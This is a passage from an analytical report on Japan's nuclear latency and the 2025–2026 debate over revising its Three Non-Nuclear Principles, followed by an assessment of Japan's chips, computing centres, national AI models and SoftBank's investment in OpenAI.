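Some scholars think Satō spoke in favour of a Japanese bomb mainly to get his guarantee, though others are less certain. Samuels and Schoff see a consistent pattern in which Japan signals concern when its security worsens, and Washington then responds. The French defence ministry's research institute, IRSEM, also concludes that Japan has cultivated its latency and uses it for diplomatic leverage.

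The pattern is suggestive, but Washington had other reasons to reassure Japan. It needed its bases in Japan, and a North Korean nuclear test would have called for a public statement in any case. According to Samuels and Schoff, Japan asked about American forces and promises in 2009 and 2013 without threatening to build nuclear weapons.

South Korea, unlike Japan, has no enrichment or reprocessing plant. In January 2023 its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said the country might build nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew. That April the United States agreed to create a joint group with South Korea to consult on nuclear planning. If South Korea could get this agreement without such plants, Japan's plutonium may have added little to Japan's influence.

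Johnson's and Ford's promises to defend Japan both came before the country completed the Tokai plant, so the plutonium stockpile cannot have prompted them. At most, Washington was responding to the possibility that a rich and technically capable ally would one day want a bomb.

Latency may have helped Japan get more attention since then. Consultations that began in 2009 let it discuss American nuclear strategy, as NATO members had done for decades. Japan had enough influence to obtain promises and meetings, but not enough to make Washington keep the nuclear Tomahawk, a cruise missile whose retirement Japan had worried about. The United States announced the retirement in 2010.

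### Whether Japan has a recessed deterrent

A recessed deterrent should at least deter someone, or be part of a government's plan to do so. Some Japanese politicians have described nuclear power as such a deterrent, and *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* says Japan seems to believe its programme has deterrent benefits. But no Japanese government has publicly said what attack would make it build a weapon or how it would use one. Kubo's memorandum, the clearest statement of a strategy, was about keeping the Americans committed.

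The label also misdescribes Japan's current protection, which comes from finished American weapons. Fuhrmann argued in a talk summarised in NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025) that many states may be better off with latency than with an arsenal. For Japan, that advantage depends heavily on having a nuclear-armed ally.

"Latent capability" is therefore the better term for what Japan has, and some of its leaders regard it as insurance. The capability could become a recessed deterrent if the American guarantee ended and Japan made clear what would cause it to build nuclear weapons.

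## The dispute over the principles since Abe's 2022 remarks

On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, former prime minister Shinzo Abe said on television that Japan should discuss nuclear sharing and not treat the subject as taboo. Ukraine had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in the 1990s in return for security assurances, which had not protected it. The next day Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, who represented a Hiroshima constituency, told the Diet that sharing was unacceptable because Japan upheld the Three Non-Nuclear Principles. LDP lawmakers discussed the idea with outside experts in March but did not pursue it.

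In December 2022 Kishida's cabinet adopted a new National Security Strategy. The cabinet planned to double defence spending to about 2 per cent of GDP and acquire the means to strike back at an attacker's territory, as *Rethinking Japan’s National Defense* recounts. But it did not change nuclear policy, and said in the strategy that Japan would continue to adhere to the principles.

Sanae Takaichi, then one of Kishida's ministers, says she had asked him to delete the word "adhere" from the strategy. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk relays her account from the Sankei Shimbun but misdates the strategy to 2024. In a 2024 book on national power, she wrote that Japan should keep the principles of not possessing and not producing nuclear weapons. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, which drew on The Japan Times, she considered the third principle unrealistic for a country that expected American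 nuclear protection and thought it could become an obstacle in an extreme crisis.

Shigeru Ishiba went further in a September 2024 essay for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He proposed an Asian version of NATO that would consider sharing American nuclear weapons or bringing them into the region. He became prime minister days later and did not pursue the proposal in office.

### Port calls, hosting, sharing and possession

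These politicians were talking about different arrangements, which the debate often runs together:

| Arrangement | Whose weapons | Who could order their use | Principles affected | Who has backed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency port call | American, aboard a visiting ship | The US president | Introduction | Takaichi's government |
| Hosting | American, kept at bases in Japan | The US president | Introduction | Ishiba, as an option for the region |
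| Sharing | American, kept in Japan, with Japanese forces helping to plan or deliver their use | The US president, with Japan able to refuse its part | Introduction, and arguably possession in wartime | Abe and the Japan Innovation Party, as a subject for discussion |
| Possession | Japanese | The Japanese government | Possession, and production if Japan built them | An unnamed official in Takaichi's office |

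In NATO's version of sharing, the United States keeps nuclear bombs under its own guard at European bases. In a war, the president could release some of them to allies' aircraft. NATO governments argue that this complies with the NPT because the weapons stay in American custody until then. Japan would break the treaty by building its own bomb unless it had first withdrawn.

Hosting or sharing American nuclear weapons would not necessarily lead Japan to build its own. Germany and Italy have hosted American bombs for decades without building their own. Some advocates of a Japanese arsenal also dislike sharing. Yoshiaki Yano, a retired general who wants Japan to consider its own submarine-based nuclear weapons, told the newspaper Sekai Nippo in December 2026 that sharing would increase the danger on Japanese soil while leaving the decision to use the weapons with an American president, who would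 use them only if that suited the United States. His objection applies equally to port calls, since the president would control those weapons too.

### Takaichi's first months in office

Takaichi became prime minister on 21 October 2025. Komeito, a party long cautious about military policy, had just left the coalition, and the LDP governed instead with the Japan Innovation Party (JIP), which wanted to loosen the nuclear rules. The new partners agreed to revise the 2022 strategy and its two companion documents, on defence goals and procurement, earlier than the government had expected, which was around 2027 (Sekai Nippo).

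On 11 November 2025 Takaichi declined to tell the Diet whether Japan would keep to the principles. She said it was not the time for a statement, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Trud, which cited the Mainichi Shimbun. On 26 November she told the Diet that she stood by the principles and had not instructed those revising the documents to review the principles. But Kyodo News later reported that she had privately urged colleagues in late 2025 to take up such a review, according to the Azerbaijani site Haqqin. Both accounts could be true if she raised the idea without formally ordering a review.

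In December an official working on security policy in Takaichi's office told reporters, on condition of anonymity, that Japan should possess nuclear weapons, though the official acknowledged that this would be difficult. The government's chief spokesman responded that Japan's policy had not changed, and the opposition leader Yoshihiko Noda called for the official's removal. The remark went well beyond Takaichi's book, which had defended the ban on possession. It showed that at least one person close to her favoured a bomb, but not that the government was considering one.

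### From the January debate to the October answer

Before the lower house election of early 2026, Takaichi settled on wording that she would use for most of the year. In a leaders' debate on 26 January, she said that Japan strictly adhered to the principles "as policy" but that she could not predict the outcome of the revision. On the third principle, she said she followed Okada's 2010 answer about emergency port calls, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti.

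In April she convened a panel of fifteen experts to advise on the documents, and in June both coalition parties submitted proposals. The JIP called for a "realistic review" of the ban on introducing nuclear weapons and for talks with Washington on making its nuclear protection more effective. The LDP's proposal did not mention the principles, according to the disarmament campaigner Akira Kawasaki.

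Takaichi's office may have encouraged the JIP to say what the LDP would not. In August the *Mainichi Shimbun* quoted a JIP source as saying that the office had asked the party to "go a step further". The proposal closely followed the views of Kazuhisa Shimada, a former senior defence official. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, relayed the *Mainichi*'s account in English in *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026). The account rests partly on an unnamed politician with an interest in sharing responsibility for an unpopular idea, but it fits what Takaichi had written before taking office.

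In late July, Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi also said that Japan should discuss nuclear policy without taboo. He pointed to France, which planned to enlarge its arsenal, and to Finland, whose parliament had lifted its ban on bringing in nuclear weapons that June. Neither country offers a precedent for a Japanese bomb, because France already had nuclear weapons and Finland had only allowed in those of its allies.

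Takaichi again avoided a commitment on 27 July, according to *Takaichi evades clear stance on Japan's non-nuclear principle amid domestic, international concerns* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In Hiroshima on 6 August, the anniversary of the atomic bombing, she repeated that Japan upheld the principles "as policy" and declined to discuss a possible review, according to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk. She took the same position in Nagasaki on the anniversary of its bombing three days later. On 10 August Nihon Hidankyo, the survivors' federation, marked its own seventieth anniversary with a statement accusing the government of trying to change the principles and the constitution without sufficient debate.

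The question came up again in the Diet on 14 October, when Shinichi Isa of Komeito argued that neither a prime minister's judgment nor a cabinet decision could overturn the principles, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun, a small news site, reported from the party's account. Takaichi replied that the government was upholding them but that there was "still room for discussion" about the wording in the new documents. Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026) reports that the Nikkei newspaper took her to mean she might keep the principles but change how the documents described them.

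### The plan for an emergency exception

The government then proposed roughly that. Sankei reported in early October that officials were considering an exception for nuclear-armed ships in an emergency, but had not decided what would count as an emergency or how to get local authorities to agree (Moskovsky Komsomolets, 2026). Kyodo and other media carried similar reports on 5 November. On 10 November a senior official told reporters that the documents should state the exception explicitly, according to Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026).

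The LDP and the JIP opened working-level talks the same day on the principles, nuclear-powered submarines and defence spending. By 20 November the government's draft included the exception, according to a Kyodo report relayed by the Hong Kong site HK01. Keitaro Ohno, a senior LDP policy official, was less definite on television, calling a clear statement of the exception "one option" (Global Times' *LDP floats nuclear-powered submarine plan, sparking concerns over Japan's remilitarization*).

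The reports differ on what the exception would allow. Okada had spoken of a temporary port call, and the Asahi Shimbun's account, relayed by the Ukrainian site Obozrevatel, also limits the exception to American naval visits. Jiji Press and Kyodo describe a provision that would let nuclear weapons into the country in an emergency. The wording matters because if the final text says only "introduction", a future cabinet could use it to justify stationing weapons on land, which Okada's answer did not cover.

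The expert panel seems more cautious than the government. Its late-November draft would keep the "basic philosophy" of the principles, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Panel to Seek Comprehensive Decision on Nuclear-Powered Submarines*. According to a summary on the aggregator Headtopics, the notes would record members' arguments for flexibility and for reviewing the third principle, along with a warning to keep the debate on deterrence separate from the principles. The panel planned to hold its final meeting as early as 7 December, and the government planned to adopt the documents in mid-to-late December. No final decision had become public as of 3 December.

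Kawasaki objects to this timetable. The Diet's session was to end on 12 December, leaving lawmakers only days to debate the panel's advice before the cabinet acted. He thinks the cabinet should not change a policy this way when the Diet has repeatedly affirmed it by unanimous resolution. The cabinet has the legal power to do so, but the resolutions made the principles more than one government's preference, so bypassing the Diet would weaken the other two principles as well.

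### The arms-export rules

On 24 November the Asahi Shimbun reported that the government might also remove a reference to the principles from the preamble to Japan's rules on arms transfers. The preamble says that Japan's basic policy is to avoid becoming a military power that threatens others and to observe the Three Non-Nuclear Principles. A government source said the passage dated from the coalition with Komeito and no longer suited a government that wanted to expand arms exports. The government had already revised the rules in April to allow exports of lethal weapons in principle (Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026)).

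A former LDP minister replied that the reference had never obstructed exports, and that the reaction at home and abroad could outweigh the benefit of removing it. UA.News' *Japan considers changing non-nuclear reference in arms transfer rules* relays the remark from The Japan Times. He seems right about the exports. The deletion would not permit anything new, since the same government says it will keep the principles in the security documents. But the principles are not law, so they depend on governments continuing to repeat them, and the deletion would remove one place where they do.

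### Submarines with nuclear engines

The coalition's argument over submarines is about propulsion. A nuclear-powered submarine can stay underwater for months and need not carry nuclear weapons, and Yano says owning one would not conflict with the principles. American nuclear-powered ships already visit Japan. *Newtalk* confused propulsion with weapons when it reported that the emergency exception would allow nuclear-powered vessels to enter.

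The JIP's June proposal called for nuclear-powered submarines, while the LDP's asked only for a study that included "next-generation" propulsion. Seiji Maehara, a veteran JIP lawmaker, wants at least eight as soon as possible, according to *Hơn 50 năm tuân thủ 3 nguyên tắc phi hạt nhân*, an overview in the Vietnamese newspaper Tuổi Trẻ. HK01 gives an estimated cost of about a trillion yen each. In its draft, the government says only that it will begin considering them and reach a conclusion early. Opponents argue that the submarines would conflict with the Atomic Energy Basic Act, which limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes, and on 20 November campaigners gave the Defence Ministry a petition with nearly 47,000 signatures.

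Nuclear-powered submarines could affect Japan's latent capability more than port calls would. Japanese engineers would gain experience with military reactors, and standard IAEA agreements let a state withdraw naval fuel from ordinary safeguards while it is in use. Japan's nuclear agreement with the United States forbids military use of the material it covers, so Japan would have to find another fuel supplier or negotiate new terms.

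### Whether an exception would strengthen the umbrella

The case for an exception begins with Japan's neighbours China, Russia and North Korea, which all have nuclear weapons and are expanding or modernising their forces. China test-fired a ballistic missile from a submarine in July 2026. Takaichi argues that Japan cannot rely on American nuclear weapons while refusing them entry in the crisis they are meant to deter. An adversary might conclude that the allies would quarrel over access during a crisis. A stated exception would give both governments a basis for planning.

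The United States is also developing a nuclear-armed cruise missile for its submarines to succeed the nuclear Tomahawk, whose retirement Japan regretted. The Mainichi Shimbun gives an estimated range of 2,000 to 2,500 kilometres and expects deployment after 2032. Submarines carrying the missile could patrol near Japan and call at Yokosuka.

But the submarines could fire from the sea without entering a Japanese port. A port call would help with supplies and repairs and would show American commitment. However, a base is easier to attack than a submerged submarine. The missile is years away, so the government does not need to settle the matter this December.

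The proposed exception also does not solve the problem the missile would create, because it applies to emergencies, while submarines visit ports routinely in peacetime. If the US Navy again refused to say which boats were armed, Tokyo would face much the same choice as in 1960. It could exclude submarines that might carry the missile, ask Washington to keep armed ones away, or avoid asking whether visiting submarines were armed. An honest solution would require either a peacetime exception, which the government has not proposed, or an American assurance about routine visits.

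Some LDP lawmakers who specialise in defence reportedly see almost no practical meaning in the change, and a Foreign Ministry official told Sankei that its risks outweighed its benefits because of how other countries would react. A senior official made a more modest case for it in remarks reported by Nagasaki Culture Telecasting, saying the government should have its own wording and not cite Okada forever. Every cabinet since 2010 has accepted Okada's answer, so writing it down would change less than either side suggests, provided the text went no further than he did.

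This would do little to reassure people who doubt the American guarantee altogether. Yano thinks Washington would not risk its own cities for an ally, and points out that it sent Ukraine weapons but no troops. The comparison is imperfect, because Ukraine had no defence treaty with the United States and hosted no American bases. But if he is right, permission for a port call would not help, because it would not make an American president more willing to use the weapons.

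### The case against

Survivors fear that the exception would grow. Yamakawa, a 90-year-old survivor in Nagasaki, told the local broadcaster that an exception gains strength once a government creates it. He thought diplomacy should focus on preventing such an emergency, and that a military build-up would lead each side to suspect the other and arm further. Kawasaki calls the exception a loophole and wants Japan to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans hosting as well as possession. Joining would mean giving up the American nuclear umbrella in its present form, so it would be a much bigger step for the government than leaving the wording unchanged.

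Critics within the LDP worry that the change would hollow out the principles and increase tension with Japan's neighbours. Between Takaichi taking office and early August, 82 local assemblies also sent the central government or the Diet opinions in favour of keeping the principles or making them law, according to a Kyodo count that the Chinese site iFeng republished from Global Times.

The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, expressed concern in November 2025 about Japan's intentions. China's Foreign Ministry warned that revising the principles or hosting American weapons would undermine the non-proliferation system and threaten the region, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr. Both governments have arsenals that could strike Japan and an interest in keeping American weapons away from it. Their objections still matter to Japan's decision, because a measure that makes China arm faster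 could leave Japan less safe even if it reassures Tokyo.

### What the polls asked

Most Japanese respondents want to keep the principles, but the size of the majority varies:

| Poll | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Polling organisation formed by Kyodo and its member newspapers, June–July 2026 | Targeted 3,000 people aged 18 and over | 76% supported upholding the principles; 77% said Japan should not pursue nuclear sharing |
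| NHK, the public broadcaster, 7–9 August 2026 | 1,205 replies from 2,925 adults reached by random telephone dialling | 59% said Japan should keep the principles; 33% said it should review them |

The Kyodo poll's figures come from The Straits Times' *76% in Japan support upholding 3 non-nuclear principles*, which describes nuclear sharing as the United States stationing nuclear weapons in Japan for joint operation. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported NHK's results. If NHK's respondents were a simple random sample, the margin of error on its 59 per cent would be about 3 points, so chance would not explain the majority. NHK polled between 7 and 9 August, so the anniversary of the atomic bombings may have influenced some answers.

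Ronten Map, an automatically generated debate site, mentions another poll, by the Kioicho Strategy Institute, in which 41.5 per cent opposed a review and 41.2 per cent supported one. The site gives the wrong month for Satō's announcement of the principles, so its figures need checking.

None of these reported questions covers the government's plan, which is to keep the principles and add an exception. A respondent who supports that plan could tell NHK that Japan should either "keep" or "review" the principles. The Kyodo poll is clearer on nuclear sharing, which most respondents reject. In the same poll, 55 per cent wanted Japan to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons, down five points in a year, and 42 per cent did not. Some of those who want to keep the principles therefore seem content to rely on American weapons, as Satō's four pillars allowed.

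### Chinese claims about thousands of warheads

Chinese state media have followed the dispute closely. Their news reports mostly relay Japanese newspapers, and they agree with Jiji Press on the emergency exception. Their commentary makes much stronger claims. *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, a Xinhua column (Lu, 2026), calls a change to the third principle the easiest first step towards Japan's nuclear ambitions. Lu predicts that it would open Japanese ports to American nuclear submarines and let American nuclear weapons into the country under the guise of nuclear sharing. But the Japanese government has not proposed sharing. *Takaichi's claim on nuclear policy wording*, a Global Times article (Sun, 2026), quotes a Chinese expert who thinks Takaichi's talk of wording conceals her true intent.

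*Japan one step from crossing nuclear red line*, an opinion article published in Global Times on 1 December, says that Japan's plutonium would be enough for about 5,500 nuclear warheads. It cites the Japanese Cabinet Office's August 2026 report for the size of the stock, 44.4 tonnes, but the Cabinet Office did not convert that figure into warheads. The article does not explain the conversion, but its number almost certainly comes from the stock's roughly 5,550 significant quantities.

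The plutonium figure is therefore accurate, but the article wrongly treats significant quantities as warheads and counts the plutonium in Europe as if it were readily available. It also cites the 1969 Foreign Ministry paper as evidence of an undeclared "fourth principle" of preserving the potential to build a bomb, although that paper was not binding. A fairer criticism from the same material is that Japan holds far more plutonium than its reactors can soon use, and that this surplus becomes harder to explain to its neighbours as the government loosens its language on nuclear weapons.

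## What Japan has built towards frontier AI, 2022–2026

Japan has made no promise to stay out of frontier AI. Since 2022 its government has paid for a chip factory, computing centres and language models in an open attempt to catch up, but no Japanese developer has yet trained a model at the frontier. Training one takes chips, power, people and money, and Japan is much better supplied with some of these than with others.

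### Rapidus and the two-nanometre chip

Eight companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make the world's most advanced chips in Japan. By then, Japan's share of the world semiconductor market had fallen from about half in the 1980s to less than a tenth. Rapidus is a foundry, which makes chips that other companies design. It uses a "two-nanometre" process, the industry's label for the current leading generation of chip technology.

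The process comes from IBM. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to Albany, New York, to learn it and broke ground on a factory in Chitose, Hokkaido, in September 2023. In July 2025 the company produced prototype transistors that behaved as expected. Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025) reported that the company's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, would not say how many working chips it had made.

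Making a few good transistors is much easier than making a processor. Chipmakers usually test a new process next on static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory built into every processor. SRAM repeats one small circuit hundreds of millions of times, so testing it exposes faults that tests of single transistors can miss. Rapidus had planned to make working SRAM cells by summer 2026 but had not done so by November, according to unnamed sources in a later Bloomberg report, and was also having trouble keeping dust out of its cleanroom. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* infers from this that the yield, the share of output that works, is zero. That is more than the evidence supports, because Bloomberg's sources did not say whether single cells were failing or only larger arrays, and Rapidus has never published a yield.

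Rapidus still intends to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *日本晶片國家隊前路坎坷 Rapidus 2奈米技術卡關…上市恐延宕*. The experience of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced chipmaking, suggests that this is optimistic. TSMC's yield on a large SRAM test chip was above 50 per cent in April 2023 and above 80 per cent a year later, but it did not begin volume production until late 2025. Rapidus has given itself sixteen months to reach mass production, while TSMC took about two and a half years from a 50 per cent yield, which Rapidus has not publicly reached.

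Rapidus also lacks customers. In April 2026 it was talking to more than 60 firms and had given rough price estimates to about ten, according to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026), a progress report from the economy ministry. None had placed a large order by July. In October Rapidus announced 17 partners that will help customers design chips. One potential customer said it was hesitating because it already used TSMC and could not go back if it moved its orders to Rapidus and the chips failed (Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026), a Reuters report).

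Fujitsu has ordered an AI chip that will use the next process, 1.4 nanometres, which Rapidus hopes to bring into production around 2029. NEDO, the state agency that funds industrial research, is paying most of the cost, according to etn.se's *Japanskt neuronnätschip i 1,4 nm om tre år*. The chip will work alongside Fujitsu's new Monaka processor, which TSMC makes.

The government has therefore carried most of the risk. By June 2026 it had provided 2.6 trillion yen (about $16 billion), according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026), which cites the broadcaster NHK. It plans to provide about 2.9 trillion yen in total. Reuters gives $15 billion, counting only research and development support. Private investors have been more cautious. In February, 32 companies invested a combined 167.6 billion yen, as Rapidus (2026) announced. Rapidus needs roughly 5 trillion yen to reach stable production.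 The state holds only about 11.5 per cent of the votes, but its shares convert into a controlling stake of around 60 per cent if the company does badly, and a "golden share" lets it veto major decisions.

### Why a foundry is only part of the supply chain

Even if Rapidus succeeds, AI accelerators, the chips that train large models, still need several things that a foundry does not provide. Someone has to design them and write the software that lets thousands of them work on one calculation. They need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that can feed data to the processor fast enough. The processor and memory then have to go into a single package, with connections far finer than those on an ordinary circuit board.

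Nvidia, an American company, leads in design and software. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging. Japan's large memory company, Kioxia, makes flash storage, which is too slow for this purpose.

By a rough calculation, Japan's shortage would be in the design, memory and packaging needed for a working AI accelerator, rather than in wafer production. Japan's largest planned AI computer will use 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, each with two very large pieces of silicon, or 55,000 pieces in all. A standard wafer has room for about 60 pieces of that size, so if two-thirds of them failed, a foundry would need about 2,750 wafers. Rapidus plans to start with 6,000 wafers a month, so in principle it could make the processors for the whole machine in about two weeks.

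Japan has begun work on some of these missing parts. NEDO's budget for Rapidus includes packaging research. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, designs its own accelerators, and the Canadian company Tenstorrent is working with Rapidus on an AI chip for small devices. None of these efforts has yet produced a rival to Nvidia's chips for training large models. Japan is much stronger further up the supply chain, in the chemicals and machines that every foundry buys, which gives it influence over other countries' chipmakers.

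TSMC is a more dependable producer of chips in Japan than Rapidus. Its first factory in Kumamoto has made older kinds of chips since December 2024, and a second is due to make three-nanometre chips around 2028. The technology and management would remain Taiwanese.

### Computing centres

Nearly all the AI computing in Japan runs on Nvidia chips. The main public machine, ABCI 3.0, has about 6,100 Nvidia H200 accelerators. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) has run it since January 2025 for researchers and companies to share. RIKEN, a state research institute, is building FugakuNEXT, which is due to succeed its Fugaku supercomputer around 2030. Fujitsu will supply the main processors and Nvidia the accelerators.

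The economy ministry has also subsidised cloud companies, including Sakura Internet, SoftBank and KDDI, to buy accelerators and rent them out. In January 2026 KDDI opened a data centre in a former Sharp television-panel factory at Sakai, near Osaka. It can draw 48 megawatts, as much as about 12,000 households use, according to The Japan News' *KDDI Opens AI Data Center at Former Sharp Plant in Osaka Prefecture* (2026). KDDI's president said that a liquid-cooled centre normally takes three or four years to build, but that this one opened in less than a year because the factory already had power and cooling equipment (ZDNet Korea's *日KDDI "수전용량 50MW IDC, 1년 만에 구축·가동*).

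The Sakai centre is a good example of latent capacity because Japan has other old factories with large power connections. It also shows the limits of what Japan has built so far, since only part of one floor was in use when it opened. KDDI assigned its newest chips to training and the older ones to running Gemini, Google's AI model, for Japanese customers.

Other private companies are expanding their computing capacity. DataSection began receiving servers with Nvidia's B300 accelerators in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *DataSection deploys Nvidia B300 GPU servers to Japan's first AI data centre*. SoftBank said in July 2025 that its computing platform had passed 10,000 accelerators, including about 4,000 from Nvidia's then-new Blackwell generation.

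The largest plan belongs to Noetra, a company that SoftBank set up with other Japanese firms to build a national AI model. It intends to install 27,500 Rubin accelerators, with construction starting in April 2027 and operations in June 2028, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). The system will fill 382 racks and draw 140 megawatts. The state will contribute 387.3 billion yen at first, and up to a trillion yen over five years if the project passes annual reviews (TechSpot's *Japan's first national AI factory will use 27,500 GPUs* (2026)).

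Japan can supply that much electricity. The reactor Tokyo Electric restarted at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in January 2026 produces about ten times as much. In its February 2025 energy plan, the government gave expected demand from AI data centres as a reason to make maximum use of existing reactors. A centre of several gigawatts, the size American companies are now planning, would be much harder to power.

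### How long a training run would take

The estimated time to train a model is its training compute divided by the machine's sustained speed. That speed is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed and by the share of that peak the developer can sustain. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 per cent of the peak is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job.

An H200 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. ABCI 3.0 therefore has a peak of about 6.0 × 10¹⁸ and could sustain about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023:

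2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days.

Epoch's estimate of the training compute for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, is 25 times as large. ABCI 3.0 would need about six and a half years to do that much computation.

SoftBank gave its platform's peak as 13.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, more than twice that of ABCI 3.0. The table's figure for Noetra's machine is based on an assumed 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, in line with Nvidia's preliminary specification for Rubin.

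| Machine | Accelerators | Sustained operations a second | GPT-4's training compute | Grok 4's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0, since January 2025 | About 6,100 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 96 days | 6.5 years |
| SoftBank's platform, July 2025 | More than 10,000 | 5.5 × 10¹⁸ | 42 days | 2.9 years |
| Noetra's machine, planned for June 2028 | About 27,500 | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | 5 days | 4.3 months |

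Since early 2025, Japan has had a public machine with enough computing power to train a model of GPT-4's size. Its largest platform in 2025, SoftBank's, could not have trained Grok 4 in any useful time. SoftBank may have expanded that platform since, and newer private centres may have overtaken it. Matching Grok 4's training run in six months would take about six times the computing power SoftBank had in 2025. Noetra's machine would supply that, about three years after Grok 4 came out.

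These times are optimistic for the two existing machines because they assume that one developer gets the whole machine and that nothing breaks. ABCI 3.0 has many users, who would all have to stop. SoftBank's accelerators come from three generations and would be hard to use efficiently in a single run. Developers also use much computing power on experiments and failed attempts before the final run. Rubin, however, is several times faster at 8-bit precision, so a team that could train a good model at that precision would finish sooner.

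### Japanese models

Japanese companies have trained much smaller models than these machines would allow. In February 2024 the economy ministry and NEDO started GENIAC, a programme that pays for computing time for companies and universities developing their own models. Preferred Networks used it to train PLaMo-100B, which has 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on two trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a standard rule, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so PLaMo-100B needed about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a seventeenth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, and ABCI 3.0 could do it in about six days.

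Other Japanese developers have had different aims. NTT, the telephone company, designed its tsuzumi models to be small and cheap, so that a business can run one on a single accelerator. SoftBank has trained a model with about 460 billion parameters. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company founded by former Google researchers in 2023, is best known for combining and improving existing models, which takes far less computing power than training a large one from scratch.

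Developers tend to publish their models' scores on Japanese-language tests, often beside foreign models of similar size. These scores help a buyer who wants a cheap model with good Japanese, but they are weak evidence of how far the models are from the frontier. Customers' choices are better evidence. Even large Japanese companies increasingly rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or China's Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer*. KDDI has subsidised chips and strong commercial reasons to offer a Japanese product, yet it opened its Sakai centre with Gemini.

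Noetra is the government's attempt to change this. Its core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, and its 44 investors include banks, steelmakers and robot manufacturers. It plans to release a reasoning model in stages from fiscal 2026, one that handles text, images, video and audio by fiscal 2028, and one that understands physical space by fiscal 2030. The government expects Noetra to share its pretrained weights with other Japanese developers, according to *Japan, Nvidia launch world's first national AI infrastructure* (Davison, 2026). That would let many companies adapt a large model that none of them could afford to train.

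Noetra's ambition is narrower than it sounds, because its model is meant for "physical AI", the control of robots and machinery. Japan has great strengths there, including factory data that American developers cannot easily get. A model that ran Japanese factories very well would be valuable without being a frontier model. Noetra wants its model to have about a trillion parameters by the end of the decade. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of a model that size in July 2025, though Noetra's could still be much better, since the number of parameters is a poor measure of ability.

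Noetra depends on engineers on loan from its members, AIST and Preferred Networks. They have trained medium-sized models, and some have trained large ones. None is known to have led a training run on the scale of Grok 4's, and that experience is hard to gain without a computer large enough to attempt one.

### A law that promotes AI

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act set up a headquarters under the prime minister to coordinate policy and required the government to write a basic plan for AI. Officials may investigate serious harms and advise companies, which the Act asks to cooperate, but it sets no fines. A developer needs no licence to train a model of any size in Japan and does not have to report how much computing power it uses.

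The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan that December. The plan's goal is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and it treats dependence on foreign models as a weakness to correct. The economy ministry's budget for advanced chips and AI then nearly quadrupled to about 1.23 trillion yen for fiscal 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan’s government and private investors*.

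The AI Promotion Act sets no limit comparable to that of the Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955, which restricted atomic energy to peaceful purposes as Japan was starting to acquire the technology. Japan's distance from the frontier is therefore not evidence of restraint. Its position on international AI agreements is separate from its domestic law.

### What SoftBank's money buys

Japan's largest contribution to frontier AI has gone to an American company. SoftBank Group, the investment company run by Masayoshi Son, completed its latest investment in OpenAI in October 2026. It has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI in total and owns about 13 per cent of it, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026). The total investment is roughly ten times the maximum that the Japanese state may spend on Noetra over five years.

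SoftBank also took responsibility for financing Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, which it announced with OpenAI and Oracle in January 2025. In August 2026 subsidiaries of SB Energy, its American energy developer, signed twenty-year leases with an OpenAI affiliate for about 8 gigawatts of planned computing capacity. Noetra's national machine would draw less than a fiftieth as much power.

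Much of the money is borrowed. SoftBank raised $56.5 billion in the three months to September, partly to refinance older debt. This included a two-year, $11.9 billion loan from about twenty banks (Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026)). The terms of another loan, for $10 billion, depend on the value of OpenAI's shares. If their value fell far enough, SoftBank might have to put up collateral or repay early, though it has not pledged the shares themselves.

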